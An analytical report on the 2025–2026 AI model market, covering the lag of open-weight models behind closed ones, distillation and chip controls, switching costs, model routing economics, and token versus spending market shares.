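Three tests produce most of the gap, but that isn't a flaw in itself. All three models score above 90 percent in mathematics, so a better model could score only slightly higher there. CAISI also committed to its tests before it saw the results, and developers can't easily train for two of the three because the questions aren't public. The complaint about simple setups is more serious, but it applies to closed models as well, and correcting it could make the lag longer or shorter. Brand and Lambert themselves disagree about how close open models are in practice, and Brand thinks they're closer than Lambert does.

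V4 Pro may also be a poor measure of the whole field, since Brand and Lambert thought it weak for its size. Two months later the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. On PortBench, though, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro. It scored 42 percent, about half the score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

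Earlier models varied just as much from test to test. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test but was well behind it at hacking and at fixing software. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, open and closed models scored about the same for nearly a year after R1, according to Tunguz (2026). Yet during that period, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reported that no open model had matched OpenAI's o1 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, in the 11 months since o1's first version appeared.

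### Hacking

Governments have measured hacking skills especially closely because the lag is how long defenders have to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives two lags for GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, it matched models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. Still, buyers want agents for long tasks, so a longer lag on them would matter commercially. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models had gained ground.

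Open-weight models may have since lost some of the ground they gained. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model at hacking in October 2026, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months in a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, did better than GLM-5.2 on cyber tests but much worse than the leading American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never took full control by running its own code, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In AISI's network attack simulation, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American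 models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes ran only a few tests. They also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results exaggerate what an ordinary customer could do with those models.

### Does catch-up time halve?

The best evidence that followers are catching up faster comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that no single set of tests can cover the whole period, because developers train for each test until its scores no longer distinguish between models. They divide the period into three eras, each with its own tests, and measure how long open models took to match that era's first closed model.

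| Era | Tests include | First closed model | First open model to match it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | School mathematics, short programs, trivia | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | Competition mathematics, expert-level questions | o1-preview, September 2024 | Updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Command-line work, web research, banking tasks, software engineering | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

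The 17-month figure counts from March 2023, when OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API. Counting from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 makes it 20 months. In the agentic era, open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5.

Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and they depend on the choice of tests. The updated R1, which marks the end of the second era, still trailed o1 on WeirdML. The times also measure how long open models took to reach a fixed target, while the leading closed models kept improving. By the time Kimi K2.6 came out, Anthropic had released two newer versions of Opus, and GPT-5.5 followed three days later.

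Frontier developers have also been releasing models much more often. The average time between releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. If we divide each catch-up time by these intervals, open models took about 2.4 releases to catch up in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third. By this count, open models have kept pace with a faster industry but haven't gained on the leaders, though each release may now be a smaller step.

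Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests for the agentic era, but Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work. They explain that Anthropic has built better products around its model, and that developers can raise their scores on public tests by training on very similar tasks. Epoch AI also thinks its figures may understate how far open models lag closed ones, because open models tend to do worse on private tests.

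Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, suspects that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American leaders do, because they want to always look close behind. He finds that the Chinese models handle long stretches of text less well, so users have to restart an agent more often. But he considers these models strong, and closed models can also disappoint in use despite high scores. Gemini 3, for example, had excellent scores, but few people used it for agents.

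### How followers catch up

Companies that follow the leaders can skip the experiments that failed, and much of what worked is public. Raschka (2026), in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, describes an Upstage model that uses Moonshot's method for processing long texts, and a Cisco security model built on IBM's weights. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 with software it has published, and more than doubled the speed of one stage of training by improving how its computers worked together. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so Z.ai didn't have to repeat the most expensive part of the work.

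Followers can also learn from a leader's product. In distillation between companies, the follower sends a leading model many questions, discards the poor answers, and trains its own model to produce the good ones token by token. The follower doesn't need to have the leader's weights or know how the leader trained them. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost about $200,000 at Fable 5.2's output price, far less than training a frontier model.

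A company that distills a rival's model can copy only the answers it gets, however. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so weak at exploiting software flaws. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against such requests, which leaves a follower with few good examples. But the uneven results could also arise if the company didn't train its model for hacking.

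Lambert thinks people overestimate how much distillation helps followers catch up. Recent progress has depended heavily on practice environments, in which a model attempts a realistic task, such as repairing a program, and a checker scores the result. The leading American labs pay specialist firms large sums for new environments, and followers buy them later for much less. If Lambert is right, a complete ban on distillation would slow followers less than its supporters hope.

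Efficient design reduces the computing that followers need. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used about 11 times as many, 6.6 × 10²⁵, to train GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. Dario Amodei estimates that training gets four times cheaper each year, which would explain only a twofold saving in that time. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, but if it is even roughly right, Moonshot saved a great deal of computing by building on what others had already learned.

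### What could slow them down

OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Sellers have a hard time stopping distillation on their own, because a rival that sends a million questions may look much like a good customer.

A leader could also keep its best model to itself. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that if Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, about 114 days passed before it released Fable. OpenAI had earlier held GPT-4 for longer, 218 days. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't use, and its developer can meanwhile use it to build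 the next one. But the developer gives up sales while it waits.

Chips are the other obvious limit. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, so they didn't have to import any. Since November 19, 2026, the US has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release day as before, the longer wait between releases would add about three months to Moonshot's average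 lag.

Some people expect a much larger effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* includes the argument that fully closing the loopholes in US controls would produce a lead of years instead of months. But AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* describes a competitive open-weight model developed without Nvidia hardware. One such model doesn't show that Chinese companies can get enough chips of their own, and DeepSeek was short of them in 2026. The new rule is too recent to have affected any of the measured lags.

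Lambert's main concern is that open models will struggle to keep up in the next areas of work, such as accounting, law and health care, where tasks need private data and expert checkers. Programming suited them because so much code is public. Governments might also restrict open weights. Lambert warned in *6 months to live for open models* (2026) that US policy could make open models "a permanent second class citizen." Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

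### Why companies give weights away

A company can profit from a free model by selling something that people use with it. Suppose a customer will pay up to $10 for a job that needs both a model and computer time. If the model's owner charges $6, the company renting out the computer can charge at most $4. If the model is free, that company can charge up to $10, or charge less and sell more. Economists call such products complements, and companies have long made one cheap to sell more of the other.

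Nvidia fits this description best. It sells chips, and Lambert explains in *Interconnects* that it would rather have thousands of customers than a few giants that can design their own chips. *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* (Lambert, August 2026) put Nvidia's investment in open models at $26 billion. Nvidia publishes the data and training code for its Nemotron models as well as the weights, so that other companies can build their own models instead of buying from OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, appeals to the public interest, arguing that open-source software lowered costs and gave engineers a shared foundation of knowledge. That argument may be sincere, but Microsoft also rents out computers, so it could gain if more companies run open models.

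Meta has changed its mind about open weights twice. It made its name in AI with the open Llama models, then released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. In August it published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release those of Muse Spark 1.2. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, sees the return to open weights as a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware that Meta doesn't control. Before that return, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to keep some of its largest models closed, and noted that Alibaba had done the same with its most powerful Qwen models. Both companies seem to think their best models are worth more to them closed.

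Chinese start-ups have less to sell alongside their models, although Z.ai offers subscriptions for programmers and Moonshot sells API access. According to CAISI, Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, but its market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. In the simple pricing model described earlier, a follower earns nothing until it overtakes the leader. Shareholders can fund it in the meantime, so low revenue alone won't remove these rivals.

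In the second half of 2026, more of the new open-weight models came from the United States and Europe. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, released the large model Inkling in July. Mistral, in Paris, published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (October 2026). Amazon, the largest cloud provider, followed with Ergo on December 1. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65 percent of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests, so the best open models were still Chinese. The American and European releases matter mostly because buyers could switch to them if chip controls or new laws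 cut off the Chinese models.

### A constant lag can hide a growing gap

Lead time depends on customers as well as test scores, so the estimates of four to eight months are probably a minimum. In the earlier pricing example, the leader needed five months to recover its training costs, which an eight-month lead would allow but a four-month lead would not.

How much a lead of a given length is worth depends on how fast models improve. Lyptus Research measured hacking ability by how long a task would take a human expert. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the length of task the best models could handle had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were 5.7 months behind. If ability doubles every *d* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader can handle tasks

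2^(*L*/*d*)

times as long. With a lag of 5.7 months, that comes to 1.5 times at the older pace and 2 times at the newer one. If the doubling time fell to three months, it would be 3.7 times, although the follower would be no further behind on the calendar.

Even if the leader and a follower improve at the same steady pace, the gap between them in hours keeps growing. The best models in the Lyptus study could handle tasks of about three hours, so a follower one doubling behind could handle an hour and a half. After three more doublings, the leader would be at 24 hours and the follower at 12. A customer with a 20-hour job would have good reason to pay for the leader's model, while one whose longest job takes eight hours could use either.

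## How easily do buyers switch models or spread work across several?

A programmer can move a coding agent to another model in seconds. Woolf points out that some agent programs have a toggle for this, and that a request sent through OpenRouter needs only a different model name. A company that has built a model into a product often needs weeks to switch. Many companies keep their current supplier and add a second.

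### What a business has to change

Replacing the model in a working application can involve eight kinds of change. A marketplace such as OpenRouter deals with only some of them.

| What changes | Why | With a marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Developers use different formats for requests and replies | One format covers hundreds of models |
| Prompts | The same instructions can work differently on another model | No help |
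| Tests | Engineers have to check the application's answers again | No help |
| Cached context | A model can't reuse text that another model has processed and stored | No help |
| Agent software | Engineers fitted its tools and instructions to the old model | No help |
| Stored memory | Notes from past work may sit in the old supplier's product | No help |
| Security approval | Another company will handle the buyer's data | The buyer has to approve the marketplace too |
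| Contracts | Each supplier has its own terms and bills | One account and one bill |

Switching models takes longer than many executives expect. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47 percent of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working application during the previous year. Of those, 70 percent needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36 percent needed more than a month, and only 13 percent found the change almost effortless. In 45 percent of cases, the company either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the old model.

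Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of Box, told Marshall that engineers tailor their software to one model, so a newer model can perform worse in it. Some companies also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, and have to repeat this for each replacement. PayPal now fine-tunes less, partly for that reason.

The survey question covered upgrades from the same supplier as well as moves to a rival, which are probably much rarer. According to BigDATAwire, Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed over 150 technical leaders a year earlier and found that vendor switching was rare, at 11 percent.

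Whether switching models is worthwhile depends on how long the saving will last. Suppose a company pays $20,000 a month for a model, and a rival would charge $12,000 for the same work. If switching takes $32,000 of engineering time, it pays for itself in four months. But if the company expects its current supplier to match the rival's price within three months, switching would save at most $24,000, so the company should stay. A price war can therefore give customers a reason not to switch. A company with the same application but ten times the bill would recover the cost in 12 days, so the biggest spenders have the most reason to switch.

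Slow switching also gives a leading developer more time to earn money. In the earlier example, a four-month lead was one month too short to recover the cost of training. If customers took another month to leave after the rival caught up, the developer would break even. But slow switching hurts a leader that has to win its customers from another developer.

### Paying for several models

Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms on Microsoft Azure that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of those firms still put over 90 percent of their use on a single model, although a substantial share gave a second model at least 15 percent. The researchers think most were experimenting.

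These figures count models, not suppliers. A firm that used a large and a small OpenAI model counted as using two, while a firm that bought OpenAI's models on Azure and Claude from Amazon counted as using one.

Spending records are better for counting a buyer's suppliers. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, which uses payments by American businesses that manage their spending through Ramp, found that 79 percent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI in January 2026. Each company lost about 4 percent of its customers a month, so Ramp concluded that businesses were adding Anthropic to OpenAI, not replacing one with the other. But in May, Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier.

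Dividing businesses by which of the two companies they paid makes the two findings easier to reconcile. The April figures below follow from Ramp's estimate that 52 percent of businesses using either company used both.

| Share of businesses paying for | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI only | 20% | 9% |
| Both | 16% | 23% |
| Anthropic only | 4% | 12% |

The group paying for both OpenAI and Anthropic grew by 7 percentage points, so adding a supplier was common. The group paying only Anthropic tripled. The total share of businesses paying for AI rose by 4 points, so new buyers can account for only part of that growth, and some businesses must have dropped OpenAI. A loss of 4 percent a month would add up to 39 percent over a year.

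Companies that use several models don't necessarily move to the newest ones. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, based on records from more than a thousand customers, found that over 70 percent of organizations used three or more models. Yet in March 2026 the most common model in the requests it examined was still GPT-4o, nearly two years after its launch. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 large companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. They found that 81 percent were using or testing three or more model families, but many of OpenAI's customers kept older models because they worked well enough. Wang and colleagues think switching is getting harder, which favors suppliers that won customers early. Their firm has invested in OpenAI, so it has a financial interest in that conclusion.

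### What draws users to a new model

New releases can also show which models buyers treat as substitutes. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked daily use on OpenRouter around three launches in early 2025. Each new model gained users quickly before growth leveled off within a few weeks.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival models showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, soon overtook every model Fradkin compared it with, and use of those models didn't fall at the same time. Fradkin interprets this as Gemini expanding the market. But these totals don't track individual customers, so some could have switched from rival models while growth in other customers' use hid the loss.

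Claude 3.7 Sonnet also kept its users after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's model cost $1.25 per million input tokens, compared with $3 for Claude, and scored 73 percent on a coding test, compared with Claude's 60 percent. If buyers had cared only about price and test scores, Claude should have lost much of its usage. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the tests didn't measure, had a stronger brand, or worked better with programmers' tools.

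Buyers also resisted switching to open-weight models in 2025. These models cost 87 percent less than closed models with the same test scores, but accounted for only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens that December. Tunguz (2025) concluded that developers of closed models could still charge a premium for a customer's most important work.

Many buyers switched to cheaper models more quickly in 2026. Vercel (2026) found that DeepSeek's share of the tokens passing through its service rose from under 1 percent to 17 percent in one month. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share had reached a record 62 percent by August 22, up from about 11 percent in April. The company Lindy moved all its work from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek V4 and put the savings at millions of dollars in an announcement quoted by Tunguz.

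Spending shifted much less than token use. DeepSeek's share of tokens rose to 17 percent while its share of spending stayed near 1 percent, so its tokens cost on average about a twentieth as much as other providers' tokens. Anthropic's share of spending rose from 61 to 65 percent in the same month.

Vercel's customers are also unusual. In June 2026, only 5.8 percent of businesses that bought AI used a service that offers many models, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Those businesses spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, compared with about $11 for all businesses that bought AI, and 96 percent of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. The heaviest users added cheap models to the expensive ones they already had.

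### A test of how far buyers follow price

OpenRouter customers could buy two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, at half price from July 27 to August 14, 2026. OpenAI cut its own prices on July 30, and from then on Terra cost 60 percent less than before and Luna 90 percent less. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at full price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use during the promotion with use from July 8 to 26.

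| Model | Change in price | Daily tokens | Customers' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | −60% | 5.6 times | about 2.2 times |
| Luna | −90% | 13.8 times | about 1.4 times |
| Sol | none | 1.1 times | about 1.1 times |

The last column multiplies the change in tokens by the price after July 30. Its figures are slightly too low because the discounts were smaller during the first three days. All three models launched on July 9, so if Terra and Luna had grown only because they were new, Sol should have grown about as fast.

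Terra and Luna's combined share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent. Other developers' share fell by 5.3 percentage points and the share of OpenAI's other models fell by 1.9, so OpenRouter concluded that about three quarters of the gain came from other developers.

But rivals can lose market share while selling more tokens, and most of them did. Total use of OpenAI's models nearly doubled while their share rose from 7.1 to 12.4 percent. Those figures imply that use of all models on OpenRouter grew by about 12 percent, and use of rivals' models by about 5 percent. Anthropic was an exception, with no increase.

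How much the discounts took from rivals depends on how fast the rivals would have grown without the discounts. For every 100 tokens that customers had used each day before the promotion, they now used about 8 more from Terra and Luna. If rivals would not have grown otherwise, the discounts took nothing from them overall. If rivals would have grown by 11 percent, as Sol did, they lost about 5 tokens per 100, or two thirds of what Terra and Luna gained. The rest of that gain was new use or came from OpenAI's other models.

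After the promotion ended, about 32 percent of the more than 100,000 customers who had tried Terra or Luna used them again within six days. Daily use of the two models was 38 percent higher than during the promotion, although OpenRouter attributes this mostly to "a few whales", or very heavy users. Luna still cost 80 percent less than at launch, so we can't tell whether customers would have stayed at its original price.

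Buyers responded to the discounts, but even when Luna cost a tenth of its launch price, other models processed more than 92 percent of OpenRouter's tokens.

### How a router chooses

A router is a program that assigns each task to one of several models. It can predict which model will be good enough, or try a cheap one first and check the answer. Mills (2026) reports in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* that interest in routers has grown with concern about costs, and that the payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy OpenRouter for more than $8 billion.

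A router that predicts needs an estimate, *p*, of the probability that the cheap model will do the task well. If the cheap model costs *a*, the best model costs *b*, and a bad answer costs the buyer *L*, the cheap model is the better choice when

*a* + (1 − *p*)*L* < *b*.

Suppose a cheap model costs $0.05 per task, and the best model costs $1 and always succeeds. If a bad answer costs $10, the cheap model is worth using only when its chance of success is above 90.5 percent. That threshold falls to 52.5 percent if a bad answer costs $2.

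RouteLLM, an early system from 2024, learned to make such predictions from the votes in Chatbot Arena. FrugalGPT, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, used the other method, often called a cascade. It tried models one after another, using a small scoring model to check whether each answer was good enough to keep.

In a hypothetical example, a buyer has 1,000 tasks and could pay the best model $1 for each. A second model charges $0.05 per task and does 80 percent of them well. Trying it on every task costs $50, and a perfect checker then sends the 200 failures to the best model for another $200. The buyer's bill falls from $1,000 to $250, of which the best model receives $200. A router that perfectly predicted which tasks the cheaper model would fail would save another $10 by skipping those 200 attempts.

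Real checkers make mistakes. If the checker accepts 20 percent of the bad answers and rejects 10 percent of the good ones, the buyer gets 40 bad answers and pays the best model to redo 80 tasks that were already fine. The last row below is again for a perfect checker, but with a better cheap model.

| Case | Buyer's bill | Best model's revenue | Bad answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model does everything | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 |
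| Perfect checker | $250 | $200 | 0 |
| Checker makes mistakes | $290 | $240 | 40 |
| Cheap model does 90% well | $150 | $100 | 0 |

With the imperfect checker, the buyer saves $710 and accepts 40 bad answers. Routing saves money overall if a bad answer costs the buyer less than $17.75 on average. For software, an automatic test can often catch the failures cheaply. If a lawyer has to read every answer, checking may cost more than using the best model from the start.

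A cascade tries the cheapest model first and accepts the first answer that meets a set standard, which Simon called satisficing. OpenRouter's automatic router lets customers set the balance between cost and quality on a scale from 0 to 10. Buyers don't pay for quality above the standard, so the developer of the best model earns nothing by improving its answers to the 800 easy tasks. The developer can still earn more by doing tasks that the cheap model can't. The standard applies only to the choice of model, and the chosen agent may still pursue its objective without limit.

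Even with routing, the best model's developer can charge more for the hard tasks. If no other model could do those 200 tasks, the developer could raise its price to $4.75 before the buyer's bill returned to $1,000. Whether the buyer would pay that much depends on what the tasks are worth. If a second model could do them too, competition would keep the price down.

### Savings and mistakes in practice

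Companies that sell routers report large savings. Palantir cut computing costs by 97 percent by moving a task from GPT-5.1 to the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, according to 潘's *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*, a Chinese article drawing on reporting by The Information. Cognition, which makes programming agents, reported that its router matched Fable 5's score on a coding test at 35 percent lower cost. Ramp advertises average savings of 40 percent with its router, and selling the router gives it an interest in telling businesses that switching is easy.

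These figures aren't directly comparable, because Palantir chose a single task while Cognition compared results on a whole test. An average saving is also hard to judge without knowing how many answers got worse. Shriyash Upadhyay, the founder of the router company Martian, told The Information that sophisticated routers can do well on benchmarks without doing as well in use, and that a user's first message often isn't enough to pick the best model. Tetrate, which also sells a router, told Marshall that its product isn't yet fully able to match models to tasks. Its customers start with one team and use the router more widely only if costs fall and the answers are as good as before.

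Agents are harder to route than single questions because switching models loses the discount on cached text. Suppose a coding agent has built up 200,000 tokens of history on a model that charges $8 per million input tokens and a tenth of that for cached text. Rereading the history costs 16 cents at each step. If the agent switches to a model that charges $2 per million, with the same discount, the first step costs 40 cents because the new model has to process the whole history, and each later step costs 4 cents. Leaving aside the cost of new text and output, switching saves money only if the agent stays with the cheaper model for more than three steps. A router that sends every step to whichever model has the lowest list price could easily raise the bill.

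Buyers therefore often do better to choose one model for a whole task, or to give a cheaper model a separate part of the work. Adobe's marketing agent uses a cheap model to select the relevant information and then sends the prompt to a larger one. Cognition's router hands simpler tasks to a second agent, which Cognition calls a "sidekick".

Such changes may already be affecting the leading models. Fortune (2026) cites Ramp data in which frontier models' share of business use fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September. Matan Grinberg, the head of the AI company Factory, thinks routing can also help the leading developers by putting their models in front of more users.

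### When the router belongs to the model's developer

A developer that controls the product its customers use can limit routing to its own models. OpenAI did this when it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT, which chose between models according to the difficulty of the request. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so sending easy questions to a cheaper model lowers OpenAI's costs without reducing its revenue.

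Owning both models protects a developer's revenue much less when customers pay by the token. In the 1,000-task example, a developer that owned the cheap model as well as the best one would collect the whole $250 instead of $200, but would still lose $750 of its original revenue. Palantir's 97 percent saving came from replacing one OpenAI model with another, so OpenAI kept the customer but lost nearly all the revenue from that task. Keeping the customer still gives the developer the best chance of selling its larger model when the customer has a harder task.

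Developers can also make outside routers less attractive. Ramp notes that by May 2026, Claude subscriptions no longer covered use through other companies' software. Subscribers who wanted to use a program that combined Claude with rival models therefore had to pay separately for Claude, even if routing would have lowered the cost per token.

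## Does having the best model still pay?

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, but still made an operating loss. Having a leading model therefore seems to pay better than ever when measured by revenue, but not at all when measured by profit. Measuring by market share or company value leads to different conclusions again.

### Shares of tokens and shares of money

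Open-weight models' share of the tokens processed on OpenRouter rose from 31 percent in the first week of December 2025 to 78 percent in the week of November 23, 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Their share on Vercel's service had passed 70 percent by October, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

Open models take a much smaller share of the money than of usage. Nagle and Yue measured both shares on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). The Vercel figures below come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), except those for August, which come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

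| Marketplace and date | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | under 4% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | 78% | just over 25% |

Vercel values every request at list price, so its spending figures exclude any discounts. In OpenRouter's November figures, tokens from closed models cost about ten times as much on average as tokens from open models.

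Rankings by tokens don't show such differences. In the week to December 7, 2026, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* with 77.8 trillion tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth with 9.8 trillion, and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's only model in the top ten, was sixth with 7.4 trillion. Opus handled about a third more tokens than Luna, but it costs 40 times as much per token. If both had the same mix of input and output, Opus would have brought in more than 50 times as much revenue, before discounts for stored text.

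Agents make token counts even less informative. By November they accounted for 79 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but only 54 percent of spending, because most of what they send is text the model has already processed. That text costs about an eighth as much per token as new input and a twenty-eighth as much as output. A model can even lose token share by needing fewer steps. The coding agent described earlier sends its model 11.9 million tokens over 100 steps. If a better model could do the same job in 50 steps, it would receive only 3.45 million tokens and look less than a third as popular in a ranking by tokens.

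Token totals also reflect heavy use by a few customers. In June, open-weight models processed 29 percent of Vercel's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers used one, according to Constellation Research.

Measured concentration also depends on whether one counts tokens or spending. Du's concentration index in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 percent. The same index, calculated from Vercel's token shares for July 2026, is between 1,800 and about 2,000. Anthropic had 30 percent of the tokens, DeepSeek about 25, OpenAI 13 and Google 11. But Anthropic also had 65 percent of the spending, which alone would contribute more than 4,200 points to an index based on spending. Vercel's market is therefore about as concentrated as one with five or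 more equal sellers when measured by tokens, but as one with barely more than two when measured by spending.

Open models have taken business from closed ones, raising their share of spending on OpenRouter from 4 percent to over a quarter in little more than a year. But total spending there grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November 2026, so sellers of closed models could lose share and still earn far more. Even if closed models had received all the spending in January, their revenue on OpenRouter would have grown about sixfold.

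These marketplaces also handle only a small share of the market. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) estimates OpenRouter's own revenue at $140 million a year as of July. If all of that came from its 5.5 percent fee, customers were spending about $2.5 billion a year through it, less than 4 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

### Turnover at the top

Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter usually held first place for only a few months in 2025. The ten most popular models that December handled about 60 percent of tokens. The same ten had handled about 30 percent in September, and none of them existed in February. Turnover remained high in 2026. On Vercel, 81 percent of July's tokens went to models added in the previous six months. Tencent's Hy4 flash was one of OpenRouter's three most used models over the 30 days to December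 7, but it lost 65 percent of its volume in the last week of that period.

This is good evidence that a single model earns a premium only briefly. It is weaker evidence that a developer does, because a model is often replaced by the same developer's next one. Among programmers, the lead passed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to version 4, and then to xAI's cheap Grok Code Fast 1. Anthropic kept the customers through the first two changes, though it had to pay for a new model each time.

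But first place across all of OpenRouter did move from one company to another. Anthropic's models processed half of all tokens at their peak in early 2025, Google's processed just over 40 percent by the middle of the year, and xAI's overtook both after August. Since late April 2026, Chinese models together have processed the most tokens every week, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

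The top place in spending has changed less. According to Nagle and Yue, Anthropic earned $2.7 million on OpenRouter in one week of September 2025, about 62 percent of what the ten largest developers earned there. DeepSeek, the highest-earning developer of open models, made $76,000. Anthropic has also had more than 60 percent of spending on Vercel in every month Vercel has measured.

Most of that money didn't come from Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5, which accounted for 13.2 percent of Vercel's spending in July, about a fifth of Anthropic's share. The cheaper Opus 4.8 accounted for more. So Anthropic's revenue overstates the return to having the very best model, unless that model also helps sell the others.

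Fable 5's return that month suggests demand for a top model doesn't depend on habit. Export controls had kept it off sale for three weeks. When it came back, its daily volume returned almost exactly to the old level, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new. Presumably some of the earlier users had found something else that was good enough, while other teams had work they wanted the strongest available model to do.

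OpenAI's position is less clear. Wang and colleagues found that it received about 56 percent of large companies' spending on models and that 78 percent of them used it. Menlo Ventures, in figures relayed by the blogger kcalhoon, gives OpenAI 27 percent of business spending and Anthropic 40 percent. Each firm has invested in the company that its own survey ranks first, Wang's in OpenAI and Menlo in Anthropic.

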